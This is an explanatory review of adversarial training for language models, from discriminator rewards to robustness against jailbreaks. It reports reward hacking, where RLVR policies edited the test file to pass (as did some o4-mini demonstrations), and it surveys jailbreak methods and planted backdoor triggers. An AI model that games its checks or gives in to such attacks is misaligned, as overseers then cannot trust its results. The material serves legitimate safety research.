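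Training doesn't follow this divergence exactly, because each policy update treats the discriminator as fixed. With g(D) = D, the update differs somewhat in direction from the divergence's gradient, but it still favours whatever is underrepresented in the policy's correct answers.

### Bug fixes and stories

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to repair programs from coding competitions, using 22,000 buggy programs with human fixes. VARL raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 50% to 65%, and RLVR reached about the same level. RLVR's policy tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to in the prompt, while VARL's edits were close in size to the human ones.

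SFT and training on the discriminator's reward alone both kept the edits small but barely improved accuracy. So the improvement in correctness came from the verifier, and the discriminator contributed the style. (The paper measured style by counting changed tokens, not by asking programmers.)

RARO successfully used a discriminator to train a policy in mathematics without a verifier, but that discriminator could compare the policy's answer with a reference answer. VARL's discriminator saw one repaired program at a time, so to judge correctness it would have had to work out whether the program ran properly.

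The second experiment used 25,000 stories people posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. Stories have no correct answer, so an AI judge compared each generated story with a human one, and the generated story passed if it won. This makes the experiment closer to RLHF with an AI judge than to ordinary RLVR. A different, stronger judge evaluated the final policies.

VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. RLVR scored slightly higher, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% of RLVR's stories were overwritten, compared with almost none from any other method. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones across 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing. But their win rate was still well below the 50% expected of stories as good as the human ones.

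The evidence for variety is partly circular because VARL's discriminator took AI-written summaries of each story's plot, style and tone as input, and the evaluation used another AI's labels for similar properties. The result doesn't show that the sentences themselves became more varied.

When the discriminator was given full stories instead of summaries, it relied heavily on their length. The policy's stories then swung between longer and shorter, training became less stable, and the judge's scores were lower. Using summaries fixed this by removing length from the discriminator's input, but it also meant that what the policy imitated depended partly on what the researchers chose to summarise, not only on the demonstrations.

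### A verifier with a loophole

The third experiment gave the policy a way to cheat. In Countdown-Code, a version of the Countdown number puzzle, a model is supposed to return two files, its solution and an unchanged test file. The training reward comes from running the returned solution against the returned test file, so the model can pass by editing the test. The researchers measured cheating as the difference between this reward and the result on the original test.

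The policy trained with RLVR quickly learned to edit the test and stopped solving the problems. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training on the original test. Here the discriminator did improve correctness, because it kept the policy from learning to edit the test instead of solving the problems. Adding the rewards worked much worse than multiplying them on this task, although the choice had made little difference in bug fixing.

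The table compares cheating under VARL and under SFT followed by RLVR, with three strengths of KL penalty.

| Training | KL coefficient β | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RLVR | 0, 0.001 or 0.01 | Above 96% in every run |
| VARL | 0.001 | 1% |

The researchers conclude that a KL penalty is a poor way to prevent this kind of cheating, since an edited test file can share most of its tokens with an honest one. But the penalties they tried were very weak. If the SFT model cheats on a problem 1% of the time, the KL penalty for always cheating can be as low as β · log 100. At β = 0.01 that is about 0.05, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. The experiment shows that weak penalties fail, but a much stronger one might have reduced the cheating, probably while lowering accuracy somewhat.

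VARL's low cheating rate is also surprising because 10% of its demonstrations, which came from OpenAI's o4-mini, cheated. A policy that copied them perfectly would cheat about as often. VARL's policy began to cheat around step 30, then almost stopped. The researchers suggest that the discriminator learned to treat cheating as a sign that an answer came from the policy. The discriminator also kept training on a random sample of all the policy's earlier passing answers, which may have preserved this association after the policy stopped cheating.

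This protection depends on the demonstrations. If most of them had contained cheating, the discriminator would have rewarded cheating. Training also took some engineering to stabilise. For example, the researchers skipped updates to the discriminator when its accuracy was above 80%, a rule like RAL's.

### Prover-verifier games

OpenAI researchers had already studied how training for correct answers can damage other qualities. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution judged these less accurately than they judged the original model's solutions.

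To address this, they train a "prover", which writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier", which scores them. The verifier is a neural network that learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, so it is closer to a reward model than to an automatic check. Depending on its prompt, the prover is either "helpful" and should write correct solutions, or "sneaky" and should write solutions with a wrong answer. In both roles, its solutions should get high scores from the verifier. After each round, they train the verifier on the new solutions and reset the prover to its original weights.

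The sneaky prover is an adversary in the sense used in robustness research, because it searches for solutions that the small network misjudges. It does not imitate demonstrations, and known answers determine which solutions are correct.

Over the rounds, the small network became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, ending at about the level they had reached with the original model. The method therefore mostly prevented a loss of legibility. The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They note that the gap might be smaller if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for readers.

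Training worked when the small network had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pre-training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable. With a network as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues did not tune the settings separately for each network size, so poor settings may explain some of these differences.

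They also tried a reward with a gate like VARL's. A solution received the small network's score only if its correctness matched the prover's role, and a fixed penalty otherwise. Training went worse than with their main reward, which penalised every solution that was less convincing than average, whether or not its correctness matched the role. They suspect that the gate let the helpful and sneaky provers drift into different styles, so the small network could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. VARL's discriminator is meant to detect stylistic differences, which may be why gating suits VARL better.

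### Scoring slices of reasoning

A verifier that checks only final answers gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every response to a prompt is wrong. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also scores the reasoning. It splits the reasoning at line breaks and at words such as "Wait" or "Therefore", then joins the pieces into slices of up to about 320 tokens. A discriminator briefly analyses each slice and labels it as sound or unsound.

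The policy's reward is 1 for a correct final answer, plus the share of the response's slices that the discriminator accepts. If the discriminator accepts 6 of 8 slices in one wrong response and 2 of 8 in another, the responses earn 0.75 and 0.25, so GRPO reinforces the first. The method averages the slice scores into one number for the whole response, so the reward doesn't identify which slice was at fault.

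The discriminator starts with SFT on judgments by o4-mini, then trains alongside the policy and receives two rewards. The first is a GAN reward for distinguishing the policy's slices from reference slices written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The second is for accepting slices from responses with correct final answers and rejecting slices from the rest.

On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 61.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen, and from 43.7% to 53.7% for an 8-billion-parameter one based on Llama. These figures average three training runs, with ten samples per problem from each. The gains are relative to the starting models, so they include the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning. An ablation on the Qwen model separates that effect from the rest of the gain.

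| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| With a frozen, untuned judge | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| With a frozen discriminator, tuned on o4-mini's judgments | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Discriminator keeps learning, agreement reward only | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Discriminator keeps learning, GAN reward only | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| Discriminator keeps learning, both rewards | 61.3 | 44.3 |

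Of the 7.3 points gained in 2024, ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 2.3. Adding the frozen, tuned discriminator contributes another 2.3. Almost all of that second gain depends on the tuning, and so partly on knowledge from o4-mini. Letting the discriminator keep learning adds the last 2.7.

The GAN reward adds 1.6 points on its own and 1.9 when combined with the agreement reward. On the 2025 exam, it adds 1.3 and 1.5 points, respectively. The adversarial objective therefore improves correctness slightly, though some of the gain could be chance. There is no breakdown by reward for the Llama model's 10-point gain.

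Training with this method took 19 hours, compared with 16 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues kept the increase small by capping each of the discriminator's responses at 128 tokens. They also tried stopping the policy after three slices and using the discriminator's scores as the only reward. This version reached 57.7%, slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, in 6 hours.

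Slice length affected accuracy more than the cap did. Accuracy fell to 57.4% with 160-token slices, which often contained no explicit error to detect, and to 56.8% with 1,440-token slices, most of which contained at least one error.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues tested style alone. They trained the discriminator to tell Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek's, then used it to move the policy towards Gemini's style. Ten experts could initially tell the policy's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time. After training, this fell to 55.9%, close to chance, even though the policy had never trained on Gemini's text.

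Liu and colleagues abbreviate their method as GAR, which is also the abbreviation of an unrelated method for formal theorem proving. *Right in the Right Way* explains that the theorem-proving method trains a model that composes problems against a model that proves them, so its adversary supplies harder problems instead of judging style or reasoning.

### Competition between two solvers

Two models can also compete directly if a verifier decides which answers are correct. *Agon* (Beliaev, 2026) trains two models that take turns as drafter and challenger. The drafter attempts a problem alone and earns an ordinary GRPO reward. The challenger reads a summary of the draft, with the final answer removed, and writes its own solution. Besides a small reward for correct formatting, it earns 2 for a correct answer and 3 if the draft was wrong.

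The two models shared the same Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and each added its own small set of adjustable weights. After training, one model wrote a draft and the other gave the final answer. The table shows accuracy on 300 hard mathematics problems.

| Training | Attempts before the final answer counts | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 23 |
| GRPO | 1 | 30 |
| GRPO, with the model revising its own answer | 2 | 35 |
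| Pair without the bonus for beating the draft | 2 | 46 |
| Pair with the bonus | 2 | 61 |

The bonus raised correctness by 15 points, which is a large gain, but each figure comes from one training run. For both trained pairs, Beliaev tested each model as the final solver and reported whichever order scored higher on the same 300 problems. The advantage over GRPO was also smaller for a larger model, falling from 31 points to 12 at 4 billion parameters.

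It is also doubtful that competition caused the gain. The drafter isn't penalized when the challenger beats it, so neither model can benefit by making the other fail. The bonus gives extra weight to correct answers when the draft was wrong, which usually happens on harder problems. Beliaev acknowledges that this weighting alone could explain the result, and the experiments don't separate its effect from that of competition.

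*SAGE* describes a game with a more direct conflict, in which a setter writes problems for a solver. The setter earns a positive reward only if it can answer its own problem and the solver can't, which favours problems just beyond the solver's ability. Training models with 1 to 4 billion parameters this way improved results by up to 10% on a mathematics benchmark and 8% on a coding one. The coding game checked answers by running the code, but the mathematics game used another language model as the judge.

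### Matching features without an adversary

A model can also learn from demonstrations at the level of whole responses without a discriminator. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) compare responses using a frozen copy of the starting model. They turn each prompt and response into a vector φ using the copy's internal activations at three depths. Training brings the policy's average vector for a prompt closer to the reference response's vector.

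For a sampled response y′ and a reference response y, the reward is

r(y′) = 2 · φ(y′) · φ(y) − 2 · φ(y′) · ( average φ of the policy's other samples )

The first term rewards similarity to the reference. The second lowers the reward for responses that resemble the policy's other samples, which discourages repetition. (In practice, the researchers also rescale the vectors so that a few directions don't dominate.)

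Suppose half the reference answers are formal, with φ = (1, 0), and half are casual, with φ = (0, 1). If the policy writes formally 80% of the time, a formal answer receives a reward of 2 · 0.5 − 2 · 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and a casual one receives +0.6. Once the policy writes each kind half the time, both receive zero. The reward changes even though the network is fixed, because it depends on what the policy currently writes. GAD's frozen discriminator did not adjust to the policy in this way.

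The method uses no verifier. The table compares it with other training methods for Qwen2.5-1.5B on coding problems, where RLVR had access to unit tests. The last column gives the SFT loss on held-out reference text (lower is better).

| Training | First answer correct (%) | At least one of 16 correct (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4 | 71.5 | 0.338 |
| SFT | 48.3 | 72.8 | 0.289 |
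| RLVR | 53.5 | 75.2 | 0.774 |
| Feature matching | 54.8 | 77.1 | 0.207 |

Feature matching did about as well as RLVR on correctness and predicted the reference text better than SFT did, even though SFT trains directly on that task. Feature matching usually included a small amount of the SFT loss, but it beat SFT even without it. RLVR made the model much worse at predicting the reference text. When RLVR and feature matching started from an SFT model and sampled a single answer at random, RLVR was slightly ahead, 52.9% to 50.8%.

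Feature matching also worked on raw GitHub code, which had no tests that RLVR could use. It raised the share of correct first answers on the same benchmarks from 47.3% to 54.8%, compared with 50.4% for SFT.

These results weaken the case for an adversary, since a fixed network improved correctness without a second model to keep in balance. But Jelassi and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on continuations of only eight tokens, whereas VARL's policies wrote up to 2,048 tokens, including reasoning that the demonstrations did not always contain. *Right in the Right Way* also argues that a discriminator can find differences that a fixed set of features misses, but its experiments did not include feature matching as a baseline.

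## Does training on worst-case inputs improve a language model?

Training on worst-case inputs makes language models harder to trick into giving dangerous answers, even with some kinds of attack that the training didn't include. No method has stopped every attack, and most have weakened the model's general ability somewhat or made it refuse some harmless requests. In older models that classified text or answered questions about a passage, a version of this training also improved accuracy on ordinary inputs. Chat models have mostly lost a little accuracy, but their training was meant to stop dangerous answers, not to raise accuracy.

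### The inner search and the outer update

This is adversarial training in the robustness sense. An inner search looks for the change to an input that raises the model's loss most. An outer update then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the changed input. The objective is

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in T(x) of loss( θ; x + δ, y ) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, y is the right response to x, and T(x) is the set of changes the adversary may make, such as adding a short string to the end of the prompt.

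Suppose a model refuses a plainly worded dangerous request 99.9% of the time, but only 5% of the time when a certain string follows it. If the loss is the negative log-probability of refusing, it is 0.001 without the string and 3.0 with it. Ordinary training on the request alone would therefore change the model very little. The min-max objective trains on the version with the string because its loss is higher.

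Unlike a GAN's discriminator, which judges the policy's outputs, this adversary only chooses inputs. Training ideally ends when no allowed change raises the loss much. (Adv-RM applied a similar search to reward models.)

The inner search takes the most computation, because even a short string of tokens has too many possible versions to try them all. Many researchers avoid searching through text by changing embeddings, the vectors that represent each token inside the model. Embeddings are continuous, so the adversary can follow the gradient of the loss, which doesn't have to pass through token sampling as it would in a text GAN. The altered vectors usually don't correspond to any real word, so nobody could type such an attack. Researchers hope that a model trained to withstand these attacks will also withstand attacks written in ordinary text.

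### Word embeddings and ordinary accuracy

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, tested embedding changes on BERT and RoBERTa, two models that learn by predicting hidden words. Their method, ALUM, minimises

loss( f(x), y ) + α · maximum over δ of loss( f(x + δ), f(x) )

where f(x) is the model's prediction. The second term compares the prediction for the altered input with the model's own prediction for the original, so it penalises predictions that change sharply when the embeddings move slightly. Liu and colleagues found that this worked better than comparing with the correct label, especially when labels might be unreliable. In pre-training, for example, several different words could often fill the same gap. To save computation, they estimated the worst change with a single gradient step.

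The table shows BERT's scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD) and on judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Adversarial SQuAD adds misleading sentences to the passages, and ANLI contains examples that people wrote to fool earlier models.

| Training | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5 | 54.0 | 47.4 |
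| Standard, for longer | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 56.2 | 47.8 |
| ALUM | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8 | 60.4 | 50.1 |

The longer standard run took roughly as long as ALUM, so extra training time explains only part of the improvement. The last two tests use ordinary text, so the robustness gained from training on embedding changes carried over to a different kind of difficulty. ALUM also raised the larger RoBERTa model's MNLI accuracy from 90.2% to 90.9%, while additional standard pre-training raised it only to 90.3%.

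A later comparison, *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022), also found that training on changed embeddings significantly improved accuracy on new examples. But changing the input text itself or augmenting the pre-training data improved robustness more.

### People attacking a safety filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, studied settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. The researchers used injuries to characters in stories as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model continued the stories, and a 304-million-parameter classifier rejected any continuation that added an injury. They trained only the classifier adversarially.

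Contractors first wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted. GPT-3 then paraphrased them to create more examples. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round. They kept the training set at 166,210 examples by removing ordinary ones, so more data can't explain the results.

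Contractors using the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The tool-assisted attack took longer even against classifiers trained only on the earlier kinds of examples, so some of the robustness carried over to a new attack. But all the attacks came from people rewriting stories, or from paraphrases of their work, and the researchers could still get descriptions of direct injuries past the filter.

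Adversarial training did not measurably worsen the classifier's performance on ordinary examples. Every version missed only two or three of the 2,447 injurious passages in a random test set, which is too few to show whether reliability on ordinary examples improved. The classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, both before and after adversarial training. This barely affected the quality of the stories because the generator could try again, but a chat model that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be far less useful.

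### Embedding attacks on chat models

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a chat model's training to refuse dangerous requests. R2D2, an earlier method, trained a model against an automated search for suffixes, strings of tokens added to the end of a request. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, changed the request's embeddings instead. Finding an attack took 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for each update of R2D2's suffix. Over a whole training run, their two methods used about 300 and 700 times fewer passes than R2D2.

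The cheaper of the two, CAT, first finds the change δ that makes a harmful response y_h more likely. It then minimises, apart from some weights and cutoffs,

−log π(y_s | x + δ) + log π(y_h | x + δ) − log π(y_u | x_u)

The first term makes a safe refusal, y_s, more likely, and the second makes the harmful response less likely. The third term is the SFT loss on ordinary conversations, which keeps the model from learning to refuse everything. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies this type of training theoretically and divides the loss in the same way, into an adversarial loss and a utility loss.

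The other method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It applies IPO, a relative of DPO, to the refusal and the harmful response. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between two responses widens, but IPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1/(2β). At β = 0.25 that margin is 2, so under attack the odds of the refusal against the harmful response should be about 7.4 times what they were in the original model without an attack.

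The first three columns of results give the percentage of 40 dangerous requests on which each attack succeeded. The second attack evolves prompts by a process similar to natural selection, and the third uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The 40 harmless requests are worded like the dangerous ones.

| Model | Suffix search | Evolved prompts | Rewriting | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | MT-Bench |
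|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 | 69.4 | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 | 67.3 | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 67.2 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 | 54.3 | 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 | 50.7 | 5.81 |
| Zephyr-7B | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 | 60.3 | 7.28 |
| Zephyr-7B, embedding attacks | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 | 56.7 | 5.51 |
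| Zephyr, R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 | 61.7 | 5.74 |

R2D2 stopped every suffix attack, the kind it had trained on, but rewriting the request still worked 60% of the time. (The paper's text gives 40%.) R2D2 also answered fewer than half of the harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered politely phrased questions, including some dangerous ones. It had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased as commands, which were typical of its training data. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, didn't reveal the problem because the standard version doesn't use the chat format.

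Training on embedding changes protected models against text attacks they had never seen. The same kind of fine-tuning without attacks lowered the success rate of suffix attacks by only 2.5 points for one model and raised it by the same amount for another, so the protection came from training on the attacks. But CAT barely helped Mistral against rewriting attacks and didn't help Phi-3-mini against them at all.

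CAPO's attack success rates of zero for Phi-3-mini also call for some caution. With only 40 requests, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. A different attack, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, still worked 17.5% of the time. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the embedding changes, the attack broke every model, as expected.

The embedding-trained models in the table lost two to four points on MMLU, and their conversation scores on MT-Bench fell too. The attacks may not have caused these losses. On two sets of science questions, Gemma, another small model, gained 9 to 11 points when fine-tuned without attacks and lost 3 to 4 points when fine-tuned with them, but Phi-3-mini did slightly better with attacks than without. These results don't show whether ALUM's accuracy gain would carry over to chat models.

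### Attacks on internal activations

Latent adversarial training changes a model's activations, the internal vectors it computes while processing a prompt. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, chose activations because they may represent concepts more directly than word embeddings do. Their adversary searches for limited changes, at four depths in the network, that make a particular harmful response more likely. They then train the model to respond safely despite those changes.

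They compared ordinary refusal training of Llama 3 8B with a version that added embedding and latent attacks. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs for the trained models.

| Test | Starting model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct dangerous requests | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewriting by another model | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
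| Suffix search | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples plus a suffix | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

The first five rows are attack success rates, so lower is better. Training used none of the four indirect attacks. It took nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2 took more than 6,000 times as much in a similar test on Llama 2. The researchers still jailbroke the model by framing a dangerous request as a question for a history class.

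Latent attacks are also useful against backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that adversarial training could even strengthen a planted behaviour, which would stay hidden until its trigger appeared. A latent adversary may be able to produce the behaviour without knowing the trigger, by changing the model's activations.

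Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models with planted triggers and used a reward model to score how safe the responses were. With one trigger present, the score was −6.95 before training, −1.27 after DPO, and 2.78 after DPO with latent attacks. Without the trigger, latent attacks lowered the score only slightly, from 4.13 to 3.92. The researchers knew roughly what kind of harmful behaviour to train against, but developers facing a real backdoor might not.

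The method seems to suppress unwanted abilities more deeply without fully removing them. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security. Retraining a model on two examples then recovered 75% of the lost performance on average, or 60% if the training to forget had included latent attacks.

A later test found a much larger increase in refusals. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training cut the share of harmless questions resembling dangerous ones that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 92.4% to 0.4%, and the share that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 94.8% to 55.2%. The models and test questions differed from those in the original experiments, and Sheshadri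 and colleagues had warned that latent adversarial training is hard to tune. Llama's refusal of nearly all these questions probably came from poor settings, but it shows how badly this training can go wrong.

### Attackers that learn during training

Liu, Jiang and their coauthors proposed Self-RedTeam, in which the same language model plays attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites a request to make it more deceptive, and as defender, it answers the new version. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmful and half are harmless. Another model, WildGuard, judges whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

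The defender gets a reward for a safe response and an equal penalty for a harmful one. It gets a second reward for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and a second penalty for doing the opposite. If each reward is worth 1, safely answering a harmless request earns 2, while refusing it earns 0. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so it can gain by provoking either a harmful answer or an unnecessary refusal. Both also get smaller rewards for following the required format, and the attacker gets one for preserving the original request's intent.

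Liu and colleagues proved that in a simplified version of this game, where any refusal earns zero, no prompt leads to a negative reward at a Nash equilibrium. The defender can always refuse, so its expected reward at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt still led to a negative reward, the attacker could do better by switching to that prompt, so the game wouldn't be at equilibrium. This safety guarantee depends on the judge being right and on training reaching an equilibrium, which is hard in practice.

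The table compares self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks, using Qwen2.5-14B with and without extra SFT on the original model's own responses. The harmless prompts are worded to look suspicious, and AlpacaEval measures the quality of ordinary answers.

| Training | WildJailbreak attack success (%) | HarmBench attack success (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) | AlpacaEval |
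|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.2 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks and SFT | 50.5 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play and SFT | 37.2 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

The starting requests came from WildJailbreak, so WildJailbreak's attacks are closer to the training data than HarmBench's. Self-play gave better protection on both benchmarks, but the resulting model refused slightly more harmless prompts. SFT restored the quality of ordinary answers but reduced the protection somewhat.

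A defender trained on fixed attacks soon handled almost all of them, but did worse on new ones. Similarly, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, presumably because the defender kept learning to resist whatever had worked.

The researchers also tested the version with SFT against attacks that adapt to the model. Prompts rewritten by another model succeeded 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8% before training, and evolved prompts succeeded 10.5% of the time, down from 17.0%. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Judges other than WildGuard scored these tests, so the improvement wasn't only from learning to score well with WildGuard.

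The drawbacks varied between models. Llama 3.1 8B's AlpacaEval score fell from 24.7 to 21.4, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it answered fell from 98.4% to 93.6%. Without private reasoning before each move, that share was only 52.8%. Self-play also took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks when neither used SFT.

Newer methods train the attacker as a separate model. *MAGIC* (2026) first uses SFT to teach the attacker to rewrite requests, because an ordinary chat model often refuses to help with an attack. It then alternates reinforcement learning for the attacker and the defender, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains both models together and reports that a separate attacker was critical, which seems to conflict with Self-RedTeam's success with one model in both roles. The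 two results may be compatible, because Self-RedTeam normalises the rewards for each role separately, which its developers found critical for learning both roles in one model.

The 2025 paper also reports that comparing pairs of responses worked better than scoring them one at a time. Its attacker writes only readable prompts, and the paper reports especially large gains against them. Mistral showed the opposite pattern after embedding training, blocking most suffixes but few readable rewrites. Combining the two kinds of training might protect against more attacks, but it could also increase refusals of harmless requests.
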